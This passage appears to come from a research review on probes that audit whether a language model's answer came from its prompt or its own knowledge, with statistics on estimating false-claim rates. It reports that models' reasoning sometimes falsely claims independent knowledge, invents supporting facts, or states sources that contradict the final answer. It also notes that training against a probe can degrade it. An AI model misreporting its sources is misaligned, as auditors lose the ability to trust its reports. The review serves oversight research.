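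Research on other kinds of error gives mixed results. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model had incorrectly matched items in its prompt. The researchers fitted each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. On all six models, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, with an average advantage of 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). When they combined two changes, the advantage remained on five of the six models.

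*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe at every model size above 410 million parameters. It recommends using both, with probes mainly useful when a system needs a warning before the model writes anything. An audit happens after the model has answered, so a source probe should have to outperform simpler signals such as output probabilities.

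For source probes themselves, the evidence from realistic conditions is thin:

- New domains: Brink and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and say that legal text, dialogue and noisy web data still need testing. Related signals can depend heavily on the task, as the authority directions of Shih and colleagues did.
- Long answers: Brink and colleagues report that their probe struggles when an answer has no clear name for it to assess. Abbas and colleagues knew which number in each answer to examine. When they scored every number instead, as a real audit would have to, their AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.
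- Multi-step reasoning: there appear to be no published tests of source probes on models that reason before answering.
- Tool use: there appear to be none here either. A probe that only distinguishes the prompt from the weights also can't tell a tool's output from a user's suggestion, since both are in the prompt.
- Retrained models: Brink and colleagues expect to have to refit their probe, but there seem to be no measurements of how much accuracy a source probe loses if nobody does.

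The causal test is also less useful for long answers. In the main test by Abbas and colleagues, about 70% of the answers contained a number the researchers could change. In two other question sets, which called for long explanations or lists, only 16.5% and 21.8% did. An auditor who relied on this test would have no evidence about most answers of those kinds.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* presents a method meant to detect whether a model has seen a document before, not where an answer came from. In a pilot, the method partly transferred when models summarised passages instead of continuing them. Scores hardly changed for a Qwen model but fell by 0.125, to 0.744, for a Mistral model. The paper also includes a prototype audit server.

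When a model reasons before answering, it is less clear which claim about its source to record. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 2,763 answers in which models had followed a false document. In 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's cases, the reasoning claimed independent knowledge of the false statement. For example, it invented a village called The Hague in Nebraska to support a document's claim about where The Hague is. Manual review suggested that about 40% of the detected cases were false positives, which would lower the figure to about 9%. In one Gemini response, the reasoning concluded that the document was wrong, but the answer followed it anyway.

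The source a model gives in its reasoning can also differ from the one in its final answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report its sources. When the reasoning contained a draft of the source statement, the final statement contradicted it in 26% of responses after training, compared with 2% before.

Their results also show that a report's accuracy can depend heavily on the type of source. Before training, this model's balanced accuracy was 0.72 for tool outputs and 0.49 for user suggestions. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score on tool outputs to 0.53, while training on four types of source raised it to 0.84. Even then, about one in six of the model's statements was wrong. An auditor therefore can't assume that the share of false claims measured for one type of source applies to another.

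### Counting false claims or judging one answer

Internal signals are most useful for choosing which claims to check further. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, a probe with 80% sensitivity and specificity flags 212 claims, including 16 of the false ones. Checking 212 claims at random would catch about 4, so the probe finds about four times as many false claims for the same number of checks, even though 92% of its flags are wrong. This assumes that the probe is equally sensitive to the claims the model gets wrong. If the probe and the model's claims relied on the same signal, the probe would tend to miss those errors, and the benefit would be smaller.

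A mismatch between the expected source and the probe's label may also help find wrong answers. Brink and colleagues compared error rates in cases where they knew which source the model needed. Errors were up to about 70% more common when the model needed its own knowledge but the probe indicated the prompt, and about 30% more common in the opposite case. In practice, the auditor won't always know which source the model should have used.

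Estimating how many claims are false requires more care. If the auditor knows the probe's error rates, the following formula corrects for them:

estimated share of false claims = [share flagged − (1 − *t*)] / [*s* − (1 − *t*)]

The estimated share of false claims can then be accurate even when individual flags are unreliable. But a small error in the specificity, *t*, can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 2% of claims are false and the auditor believes that sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, when specificity is really 75%. The probe flags 26.1% of claims, and the formula gives (0.261 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 10%, which is five times the true share.

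The causal test can estimate the share of false claims without a probe. If it finds that one in seven of 1,000 randomly chosen claims is false, the margin of error from sampling is about 2 percentage points. A probe could reduce the number of reruns by showing where false claims are more common, as long as the auditor also tests a random sample of the claims the probe doesn't flag. Errors in the causal test itself would still affect the estimate.

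Comparing two versions of a model is easier in one respect, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Khan and Bhuyan relied on this when they compared the search agents' citations with the original model's. The comparison is still subject to sampling error. For Search-R1 on one set of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −6.9 to 4.2 percentage points.

A comparison based on a probe would work the same way only if the probe's error rates were the same in both versions of the model. Retraining could change those rates, so the model might appear to improve only because the probe had become less accurate. Training a model against any internal signal may stop the signal from tracking what it originally measured.

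Using a probe to judge a single answer is much harder to justify. If one in seven claims is false, about a quarter of the flags from a probe with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be wrong. The probe's accuracy on one answer may also be far from its average, because some attention heads change roles with the prompt. If the model both copied and recalled the answer, the answer has no single source. Rerunning the question with a changed document would add some evidence but wouldn't show for certain which source the model used the first time.
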